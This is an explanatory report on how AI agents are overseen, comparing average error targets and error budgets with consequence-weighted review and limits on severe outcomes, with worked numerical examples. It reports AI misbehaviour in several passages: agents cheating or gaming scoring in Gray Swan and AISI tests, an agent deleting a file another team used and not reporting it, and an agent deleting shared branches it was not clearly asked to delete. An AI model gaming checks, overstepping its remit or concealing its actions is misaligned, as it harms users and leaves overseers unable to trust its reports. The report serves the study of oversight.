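# Average Error Targets and Limits on Severe Outcomes in the Oversight of AI Agents

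## How AI agents are overseen and how their errors are counted

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, send messages, edit files or change database records, often over many steps with little human direction. Software developers are the heaviest users so far, and offices have begun to give agents work such as sorting email, answering customers and booking travel. A busy agent can take thousands of actions a day, far more than anyone can read, so the people who oversee it have to choose which actions to check and decide what counts as safe enough. Some set a target for the average share of actions that go wrong, while others put a limit on the rare actions whose results are severe or permanent. The same reviewers might check quite different actions under each approach.

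### What an agent does

A chatbot's mistake does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake can change a file or a bank balance directly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) break an agent's work into steps. A user states a goal, a language model interprets it and turns it into a plan, and a layer of software carries out the plan with tools. The model revises the plan as results and error messages come back.

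Errors can enter at each step. The AI company Anthropic gives an example from its incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks in its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Every tool worked as designed, and the error was in how the model interpreted the request.

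An agent's tools determine what its mistakes can affect. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into three kinds: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or transferring cryptocurrency. Action tools grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads, so the trend is more reliable than either percentage.

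In this report, an action is one step by an agent that reads or changes something outside the model. This is roughly one tool call, the unit that *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses. Deciding what counts as one action takes some judgment. The automated check in Claude Code treats a chain of joined commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates what the script would do. Every error rate depends on how actions are counted. Twenty small edits to one file count as twenty actions and a wire transfer counts as one, so an agent that makes many edits can have a very low error rate per action even if its transfers go wrong.

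### Where oversight can act

Oversight is anything people or software do to check, block, limit or reverse an agent's actions. Some of it happens before the agent starts. An organisation can restrict which folders, accounts and tools the agent can use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends granting only what the task needs. For instance, a coding assistant that already has the current software manuals may not need web search.

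Once the agent is running, a gate can hold up a single action. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs, and there are three common kinds:

- A permission prompt pauses the agent and shows the proposed action to a person, who approves or refuses it.
- A fixed rule allows or forbids a type of action without looking at the particular case, such as "file reads may always run" or "nothing may go straight to the main branch".
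- An automated classifier, usually a second AI model, reads the proposed action and decides whether to let it through.

Claude Code combines all three. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply first. Searches and file reads then run immediately because they change nothing, as do edits inside the project folder, because a developer can inspect and revert them later. The classifier handles the rest, including most shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot influence its decision. This arrangement, called auto mode, was optional until August 2026, when Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in place of the permission prompt (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *How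 Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

A person can watch an agent during a run and interrupt it, and so can software. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call a human. People seem to learn to interrupt with experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop) and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it run without approving each step. An interruption can come too late, because a delete command can finish in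 under a second, before someone reading a scrolling log learns of it.

After a run, overseers can still audit what the agent did and try to undo it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, trace single actions from permission to repair, and they point out that a rollback can restore a code repository but a sent message stays public. Of the 63 public papers and technical documents about agents that they read, 37 clearly showed monitoring records and 2 clearly showed a means of recovery. Companies may well have recovery tools that they do not describe, so these counts are only weak evidence of what they have built.

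In practice, people mix these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that 50.5% set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent as it works, and 52.3% check the result at the end. In the same survey, 40.2% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also use what the paper calls co-planning, in which the developer and the agent work out a plan together before the agent makes any changes.

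### Counting errors and weighing them

The pass rate is the share of actions that a reviewer or a test judges acceptable, and the error rate is the remainder. If an agent files 1,000 invoices and puts 30 in the wrong folder, its pass rate is 97% and its error rate is 3%. An average target requires the error rate over many actions to stay below a set figure, and counts every error equally. Researchers usually test agents in a similar way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field's reliance on mean success rates, which count a harmless formatting slip the same as a deleted file.

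Those two errors differ in severity, the amount of harm an error does once it has happened. Anthropic graded coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity separate from frequency by averaging severity only over the tasks in which the agent broke a rule.

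An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with the means at hand. A deleted customer table, for example, is recoverable only if last night's backup exists. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as typical cases. Irreversibility and severity often occur together, but they are different properties. A thank-you note with a typo can't be recalled once it is sent, but it hurts no one. A wrong price in a web shop takes a minute to correct, but it may have cost a lot of money by then.

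Expected loss combines frequency and severity. It is the probability of each error times its severity, summed over all the errors that could occur. A 1% chance of sending a quotation with a $300 mistake in it carries an expected loss of $3. For a whole day's work the formula is:

expected loss = sum over classes of (number of actions × error probability × loss per error)

The tail is the small share of outcomes with the largest losses. Suppose an agent runs a firm's monthly payroll. In eleven months of the year it makes a few small errors, which the accounts team fixes, and in the twelfth it pays every employee twice. The twelfth month is the tail, and an average over the year doesn't show how large that month's loss was.

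Reviewers can check only a limited number of actions in a given time, which is their review budget. At one minute per action, one person can check 480 actions in an eight-hour day, however many the agent takes. One developer told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

Checks also make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose a check receives 50 dangerous commands and 1,000 harmless ones, and blocks 45 of the dangerous commands and 20 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 5 in 50, or 10%, and its false-alarm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Even so, almost a third of the commands it blocked (20 of the 65) were harmless, because it received far more harmless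 commands than dangerous ones.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more actions that should be blocked, and vice versa. Anthropic's classifier therefore has two stages: a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower stage that uses reasoning to review whatever the filter flagged. The second stage releases most of the false alarms, along with a few actions that should have stayed blocked.

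### An agent with three classes of action

A hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions a day at a mid-sized firm shows where these measures differ. Most of its actions are routine edits to code or internal documents. Some affect things outside the agent's workspace but can be corrected, such as a calendar invitation to a client or a change to a shared record. A few are irreversible, such as payments, messages to customers and deletions with no backup. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a broadly similar division into low-risk, medium-risk and high-consequence operations. One unit of loss is the cost of correcting one wrong routine edit.

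| Class of action | Actions per day | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected errors per day | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 9,000 | 3% | 1 | 270 | 270 |
| Correctable outside actions | 920 | 2% | 20 | 18.4 | 368 |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| All actions | 10,000 | 2.9% | – | 288.8 | 2,638 |

The figures are invented, except that the irreversible share copies the 0.8% that Anthropic measured among tool calls by its customers' agents.

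The agent makes an average of 288.8 errors a day, which gives a pass rate of 97.1%, and its expected loss is 2,638. The irreversible class has the lowest error rate of the three classes. It accounts for about one error in 700 but three quarters of the expected loss.

Hardly any day has a loss near 2,638, though. If errors occur independently, two-thirds of days have no irreversible error and a loss near 638. The remaining days have losses above 5,000. About 6% of all days have two or more irreversible errors and a loss above 10,000, and these days form the tail of the distribution in this example.

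This example simplifies the cost and timing of errors. Real irreversible errors vary enormously in cost, and most misdirected emails would cost far less than 5,000. Real errors also cluster, since a model that misreads an instruction once may misread it the same way fifty times before anyone notices. Clustering would make the worst days worse without changing the expected loss.

There are four competing approaches to overseeing an agent like this one. Managing the average means keeping the overall error rate below a set figure, and improving the agent and its checks until it stays there. Weighting errors by consequence means directing checks to where they reduce expected loss the most, so that one error with a loss of 5,000 counts as much as 5,000 errors with a loss of 1 each. Constraining the worst outcomes means capping the probability or size of the largest losses whatever the average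 is, for instance by limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across a set share of the worst cases (the worst 5%, for example). Putting fixed limits on classes of action means forbidding some types of action outright, or requiring a person's approval every time, without first estimating how likely each one is to go wrong.

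## The case for managing to an average error rate

An error rate is cheap to estimate, and that is a large part of its appeal. Take the hypothetical agent that makes 10,000 actions a day and gets 2.9% of them wrong. A reviewer picks some of its actions at random and grades each one as acceptable or not. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

p is the error rate and n is the number of actions graded. With 1,000 graded actions, the margin is about one percentage point, so the reviewer will usually get an estimate between 1.9% and 3.9%. At a minute per action, the grading takes one person about two days. The margin barely depends on how many actions the agent takes, so grading 1,000 would also be enough for an agent that takes ten times as many actions.

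Managers can compare versions the same way. If a new model halves the error rate, grading 2,000 actions from each version will detect the difference nearly nine times in ten. An improvement in severe errors takes much longer to detect. This agent makes 0.4 irreversible errors a day, so the firm would need about five months of complete records for each version to detect a halving of that rate with the same reliability.

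### Error budgets

An average target is most useful when people have agreed in advance what to do if the agent misses it. The best-developed method comes from site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for running large online services. Its central idea is the error budget, the number of failures that a service may have in a given period. Google's *Implementing SLOs* works through an example (an SLO, or service level objective, is a reliability target):

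1. Count the good events and the total. Over four weeks, a mobile game's servers receive 3,663,253 requests and answer 3,557,865 of them successfully, which is 97.123%.
2. Set a target. With no better information, Google rounds the measured figure down to 97%.
3. Convert the target into an allowance. Three percent of the requests comes to 109,897 permitted failures. A stricter target of 99.9% on 3 million requests would permit 3,000.
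4. Charge each incident to the budget. A faulty release that causes 14,066 errors uses 13% of it.
5. Follow a written policy when the budget runs out. Developers may have to stop work on new features and fix reliability problems, or freeze releases until the service is back within its target.

Google argues against a target of 100% reliability because changes to a service are the main cause of outages, so a team allowed no failures could never update anything. An error budget lets the team take risks until it has used up its allowed failures.

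In *Engineering Error Budgets*, the software company GitLab sets an availability target of 99.95%, which allows each product group about 20 minutes of failure per 28 days. A group that exceeds this limit has to put reliability ahead of new features, and a group that exceeds it three months in a row may face further restrictions. Developers and operations staff don't have to argue about each incident, because they settled the rule beforehand.

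Microsoft has applied the method to agents almost unchanged. Its draft specification, *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), sets default targets of 99.5% for completing tasks and 99.9% for choosing the right tool. Software tracks how fast an agent uses up its error budget, and issues a warning at twice the allowed pace and a critical alert at ten times. When the budget runs out, the system can send an alert, halt new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. The open-source agent toolkit that Microsoft announced in April 2026 also includes error budgets (Microsoft, 2026). According to Claw Times, if an agent's safety indicator drops below 99%, the toolkit restricts the agent's capabilities until the indicator recovers.

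Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use the budget to decide how much freedom an agent gets:

budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

The agent's scope widens while plenty of the error budget remains and narrows towards human review as the budget runs down. The hypothetical agent takes 280,000 actions in four weeks, so a 97% target would allow it 8,400 errors. It would make about 8,090 and keep its scope. In this scheme an invented action, a policy breach and a cost overrun all draw on the same budget, and Microsoft's specification likewise records only whether each event was good or bad and when it happened. Paying every employee twice would count as one error, the same as a typo in a draft.

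### Expected-cost constraints in training

Researchers who train language models use a mathematical version of the same idea. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a limit on harm:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r scores how helpful the response is, c scores how harmful it is, and E means the average over prompts and responses. The model should be as helpful as possible while its mean harm stays at or below d. If c is 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for an acceptable one, E[c] is the error rate and d is the average error target.

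Training under such a limit usually penalizes harm. The training software subtracts λ × (c − d) from the reward, where c is the measured harm and d is the limit on its mean. It raises λ when mean harm is above the limit and lowers it when mean harm is below. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that this guarantees the limit only on average over training. They instead keep λ fixed and apply the penalty only when mean harm exceeds d. They prove that the best model under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε.

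Their method still limits only the mean. With d set at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a model would pass if every response scored 0.1, or if nine in ten responses were harmless and the other scored 1. Pandit and colleagues deliberately chose not to limit every single response because that would make training focus on the worst response the model could possibly give, which they expected to be brittle. Limiting the mean is also more practical, because a few thousand responses are enough to estimate it, whereas no sample can establish the worst case.

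### Consistency across repeated attempts

A plain average may not show that an agent handles a task correctly on Monday and fails the same task on Tuesday. Pass^k measures this consistency as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^3 of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The related measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

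*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three attempts at each of 199 office tasks and consultations. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4% of the tasks at least once and 70.4% all three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82.9% at least once but only 57.8% all three times. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison shows what pass^k adds to an average score. The two models' averages were only three points apart, yet Gemini passed some attempts and failed others on 25% of the tasks, compared with 12% for Claude. Such mixed results make an agent harder to oversee, because people can stop giving it a task it always fails but can't plan around one it fails now and then.

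Ye and colleagues also made the tools malfunction on purpose. As they raised the failure rate of tool calls from zero to 60%, pass@3 stayed nearly flat for the three models they tested, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. An overseer who checked only whether the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts would have missed most of the decline.

Even so, pass^k counts every failure alike. *Claw-Eval* has 125 safety rules against forbidden actions, and an agent that breaks one scores zero for that attempt, however well it did the rest. A trivial breach therefore scores the same as a disastrous one, and pass^3 treats both the same as an attempt that left too much of the work unfinished.

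These rates also depend on the grader. Ye and colleagues gave a language model the full transcripts and the grading code and asked it to find problems. Their own system, which combines fixed checks with model judgments, had found 118 failures to recover from tool errors and 27 safety violations. The language model missed 15 of those failures and 12 of those violations. An error rate from such a grader would be too low, especially for safety violations.

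### Published cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing rates of this kind for new models. Its test of reward hacking, in which an agent games a task's scoring or breaks its rules to finish, covers 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios run in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

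| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Although the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may well be due to chance, the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is not, and a company can use it immediately to choose a model.

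Such rates may also be evidence about rarer and worse behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on unimportant tasks is a warning about important ones. There is some evidence for a common cause. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If small and large failures generally share causes, then an average target that reduces common errors also reduces rare, severe failures that it doesn't measure.

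The link may not hold as models improve, though. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has counted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. That run adds as much to the cheating rate as one in which the agent only tampered with its own score.

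### The cost of waiting

Defenders of average targets also have a moral argument, which is clearest in the debate over self-driving cars. While people wait for a nearly perfect machine, they keep using an imperfect alternative. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study that modelled US road deaths under different policies. One policy allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short run and in all of them in the long run, when the difference was often more than half a million. This is partly because the cars in the model improve with experience, so a late start delays the improvement.

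The same reasoning applies to office work. If clerks misfile 5% of invoices and an agent misfiles 3%, waiting to use the agent until it misfiles only 0.1% means more misfiled invoices every month of the wait.

Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't think a better average is enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and William Widen argue that a fleet can lower total harm while shifting risk onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths would double, and few pedestrians would have agreed to the added risk.

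Crash records now allow a partial check. Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the self-driving company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human benchmarks in a 2025 paper. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer both for cyclists and for motorcyclists. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% lower, with a confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, put that reduction at about 90%. So in this fleet, the better average did not come with more injuries to people outside the car. Deaths are harder to judge because US drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had only one or two over 127 million miles.

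The argument about waiting is sound when the person and the machine make similar kinds of errors. Kalra and Groves compared deaths with deaths. A different comparison is needed for an agent that misfiles fewer invoices than a clerk but occasionally deletes the archive, because those are different kinds of errors.

### When the target selects the worse scheme

An average target can mislead even when everyone measures correctly. Suppose the firm with the hypothetical agent can review 1,000 actions a day, and its reviewers correct every error in the actions they review. A manager who wants the fewest errors will send all the reviews to routine edits, where errors are most common. The firm could instead review all 920 correctable outside actions and all 80 irreversible ones.

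| Where the 1,000 reviews go | Errors caught per day | Errors left per day | Pass rate | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 288.8 | 97.11% | 2,638 |
| Routine edits only | 30 | 258.8 | 97.41% | 2,608 |
| All outside and irreversible actions | 18.8 | 270 | 97.30% | 270 |

The scheme that loses 2,608 units a day meets a 97.4% target, while the one that loses 270 does not. On average, reviewing a routine edit prevents 0.03 errors and 0.03 units of loss, while reviewing an irreversible action prevents only 0.005 errors but 25 units of loss.

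The target does leave a careful manager some room to reduce losses. The firm could review 48 irreversible actions and 952 routine edits and still reach 97.4%, which would cut the loss to about 1,410. But the target doesn't reward this choice, and a 49th irreversible action would push the pass rate below the target.

Error budgets for ordinary software have the same tendency. In an example from GitLab, one part of a service is slow on 500 of its 1,000 requests and another on 9,000 of its 99,000. GitLab advises working on the busier part because it uses more of the budget. Google compares faulty releases, which happen two or three times a year, with a database failure that happens once in five years and causes 72,000 errors. The releases use about twice as much budget over time, so Google would fix those first. Both recommendations make sense if one failed request is about as bad as another.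 Google's database is also restored from a backup after 20 hours. Without a backup, the number of failed requests would be a poor measure of the damage. GitLab lists counting its most severe incidents in the budget only as a possible future change.

### Separate targets for each class

Defenders of average targets can reasonably reply that a firm can set different targets for different kinds of request, an approach found in Google's own guide. A billing request matters more than a check for notifications, so it can have a stricter target. The firm could require pass rates of 96.5% for routine edits, 99% for correctable outside actions and 99.9% for irreversible ones. If all the reviews went to routine edits, correctable outside actions would stay at 98% and irreversible actions at 99.5%, and both would miss their targets. Reviewing every correctable outside action and every irreversible action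 would meet all three targets. A firm using these targets would therefore choose the better scheme, and its managers would still have simple counts and an agreed rule.

Someone has to choose those figures, however, and the only reason to demand 99.9% for payments and 96.5% for edits is that payment errors do more harm. The targets therefore still depend on a judgment about severity. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) makes this explicit by including the expected impact of failures and their reversibility in an agent's risk budget, alongside the errors already counted against it, which comes close to weighting errors by their consequences.

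Class targets also give up much of the easy measurement that made averages attractive. A random sample of 1,000 actions from this agent contains about eight irreversible ones, and about 24 in 25 such samples would contain no irreversible error. To monitor a 99.9% target, the firm has to grade nearly every irreversible action. The agent takes 2,240 of these in four weeks, so the target permits two errors. At its present rate the agent would make about eleven, and the firm would notice the problem within the month if someone recognised each error.

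Errors within a class still count equally. Sending a thank-you note to the wrong customer and running payroll twice are both irreversible, and each would use half of the month's allowance. The firm could divide the class further, but each smaller class would have fewer actions from which to estimate an error rate.

An error budget also reacts to errors only after they happen. This suits a website, where freezing releases this week improves reliability next week, but it does little for a payment that has already gone out. Microsoft's specification sets a default target of 100% for policy compliance, its most serious category, which leaves no error budget. A single violation raises a top-priority incident that pages a person immediately and cuts the agent off. Telukunta and colleagues require approval before any action in a high-consequence class runs. In effect, neither manages these actions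 to an average error rate.

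## The case for weighting errors by their consequences

Supporters of weighting by consequence think a firm should express its judgments about severity as numbers and use them directly, instead of building them into a separate target for each class. They accept averaging but object to counting a misfiled invoice and a lost payment as one error each. When errors count equally, a review plan with a 97.41% pass rate could lose almost ten times as much as one with a 97.30% pass rate. They think the firm should keep expected loss low and accept whatever pass rate results.

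### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The standard definition of risk in this tradition comes from work on nuclear power. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one down to get a curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

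Kaplan and Garrick call the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units with the certain loss of one unit. They define risk as the entire curve relating probability to damage. This is a problem for anyone who wants to minimise expected loss, which is only the curve's mean. But they also describe how to reduce the curve to a single number by assigning a utility to each level of damage and averaging, though they warn that this discards a great deal of information. They add that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation. People choose between options with different costs, benefits and risks, so they need some way to rank them.

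### Why expected loss might be enough

Expected utility theory assigns a number to each possible outcome and ranks gambles by the average of these numbers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they ranked gambles this way. The numbers don't have to be proportional to money, so a single loss of 1,000,000 units can count for much more than a thousand separate losses of 1,000 if the large loss would close the firm.

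Suppose the hypothetical agent earns its firm 1,000 units a day, and each of its 80 daily irreversible actions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bankrupting the firm. If the firm counts only its assets, worth 1,000,000 units, the expected loss from bankruptcy is 800 units a day and the agent looks worth running. Yet the firm would have about a one in four chance of bankruptcy within a year. A defender of expected loss would say that the firm underestimated the loss, because bankruptcy would also destroy its future profits, say another 4,000,000 units. With those included, the expected loss is 4,000 units a day, which is more than the agent earns, so the firm should not run it.

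On this view, a separate limit on severe outcomes is unnecessary. If the losses already reflect how much the firm fears ruin, such a limit will either lead to the same decision as the expected-loss calculation or forbid something whose benefits justify its risk.

### Which actions to review

Reviewing an action reduces expected loss by the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer stops or fixes it, times the loss. Since reviewers' time is limited, the firm should rank actions by:

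(chance of error × chance that review fixes it × loss per error) / cost of review

With perfect reviewers and equal review times, weighting errors by their consequences puts irreversible actions first (25 units of loss prevented per review), correctable outside actions second (0.4) and routine edits last. Irreversible actions would still come first even if they took ten times as long to check.

Choosing the reviews that prevent the most loss in a fixed time is known as a knapsack problem. Ranking reviews by loss prevented per minute is a greedy method for solving it, and it can miss the best set. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes left. Checking a contract would take all 60 and prevent 600 units of loss, while checking a small payment would take 10 and prevent 120. The payment ranks higher, but checking it leaves too little time for the contract. The shortfall from the best set is never more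 than the loss that the first review that doesn't fit would have prevented, so it hardly matters when each review is short. If all reviews take equally long, the greedy ranking is optimal.

Some actions are not worth reviewing even when reviewers are free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the condition under which review lowers expected loss:

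chance that the item is correct < 1 − chance it is still wrong after review − (cost of review / loss per error)

If a review costs 0.1 units and reviewers miss nothing, reviewing routine edits is worthwhile only if the agent gets fewer than 90% of them right. It gets 97% right, so the firm should not review them. Reviewing all 9,000 would cost 900 units a day and prevent 270 units of harm. For irreversible actions the threshold is 99.998%, well above the agent's 99.5% accuracy, so the firm should review every one.

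*Queue & AI* (2026) models review as a queue in which each extra minute of checking delays every task behind it, so the threshold for review rises as the queue grows and falls as missed errors become more harmful. Firms also have reason to review more when errors feed into later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that an unreviewed error does more harm when the actions around it also went unreviewed. At the rate it assumes errors spread, a firm should review about a fifth of actions if the expected harm per action is roughly a third of the cost of a review, and nearly all of them if the expected harm is 80% of that cost.

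A review also has no value unless it could change what happens. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with an AI model and five radiologists who looked for five conditions in 500 chest X-rays, giving 25 pairings of reader and condition. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted as equally bad, in all 25 pairings the cases where the reader improved the model's prediction tended to be those where the reader improved the decision. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a miss, only 7 pairings contained any case in which the reader's opinion would change the decision. Of the 10% of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97.4% had no estimated review value. The readers, images and model were the same throughout, so a firm that changes its loss figures may also have to change which cases it reviews.

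### Assigning cases to reviewers

Firms often have several reviewers with different strengths and fixed hours. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to people. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added unequal error costs and limits on each person's workload. Their system works in three steps:

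1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. Another model estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's decision per case.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, so that correct decisions are as likely as possible and nobody exceeds their capacity.

Alves and colleagues trained a system to assign cases, weighting each training example by the cost of getting it wrong. They tested it on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. In the central setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as turning away an honest applicant. Across six settings, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It did no better than random assignment in the setting with fewer alerts and the lowest cost for false alarms, where the model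 of the analysts was worse than chance at predicting who would be right.

### A review queue that missed severe errors

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a version of the ranking rule on AI-written answers. Their score is r·c·h/q, where r is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could fix it from the available evidence, h is the severity of the error, and q is the cost of review, which they set to 1 for every answer. The test set had 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other half.

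A 20% review budget covers 144 answers. Since 360 answers are wrong, at least 60% of the wrong ones must go unreviewed. Ranking by r alone left 60.5% of them unreviewed, and ranking by the full score left 60.0%, so both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers.

However, the two queues contained different wrong answers. Park and colleagues also measured exposure after repair, the share of wrong answers that remain after reviewers correct those that a fixed rule can correct from the evidence. With the full score, this share fell from 0.881 to 0.716, which means about 102 corrected answers instead of 43. But the share of total severity left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668.

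| Planted error | Ease of repair (c) | Severity (h) | c × h | Left unreviewed by the full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

A wrong conclusion is three times as severe as a wrong number on this scale but only a fifth as easy to repair, so it gets a lower score. The formula ranks errors by how much harm a review can prevent, and reviewers can prevent little harm from an error they can't fix. As a result, nobody reviewed any of the overstated scopes. In a workplace, the firm would also not learn how often such errors happen or how much harm they cause.

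Park and colleagues chose the weights by hand. If they had given wrong conclusions a severity above 5 instead of 3, wrong conclusions would have outranked wrong numbers at equal risk. When they varied the ease-of-repair weights at random by up to 0.3, the full score still did better on exposure after repair in 84.3% of trials, but they did not vary the severity weights. The rise in unreviewed severity also depends on the risk estimates. In a pilot with 200 answers, where a language model estimated the risk, the full score left 0.643 of the severity unreviewed, less than the 0.688 left by risk alone.

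Ease of repair should matter less when a reviewer must approve an agent's actions before they take effect, because the reviewer can refuse a suspicious payment without knowing the correct amount. Park and colleagues, by contrast, gave no credit for withholding an answer. When approval is required, c should be the chance that the reviewer recognises the error.

### Severity scales that are too narrow

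Weighting changes little if the weights are close together. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade errors from 0 to 10, then gave the worst violation in each task a weight of 0.25 (a grade up to 5.5), 0.5 (up to 8) or 1 (above 8). Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations)

Kaplan and Garrick have been credited with defining risk as probability times consequence, although they had objected to that definition. When errors are weighted this way, an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that destroys data in 1% of tasks.

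They ran 15 models five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

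Overall reliability in that study is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because averaging could hide the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. A defender of weighting could reply that averaging hides the catastrophe only because its weight can't exceed 1.

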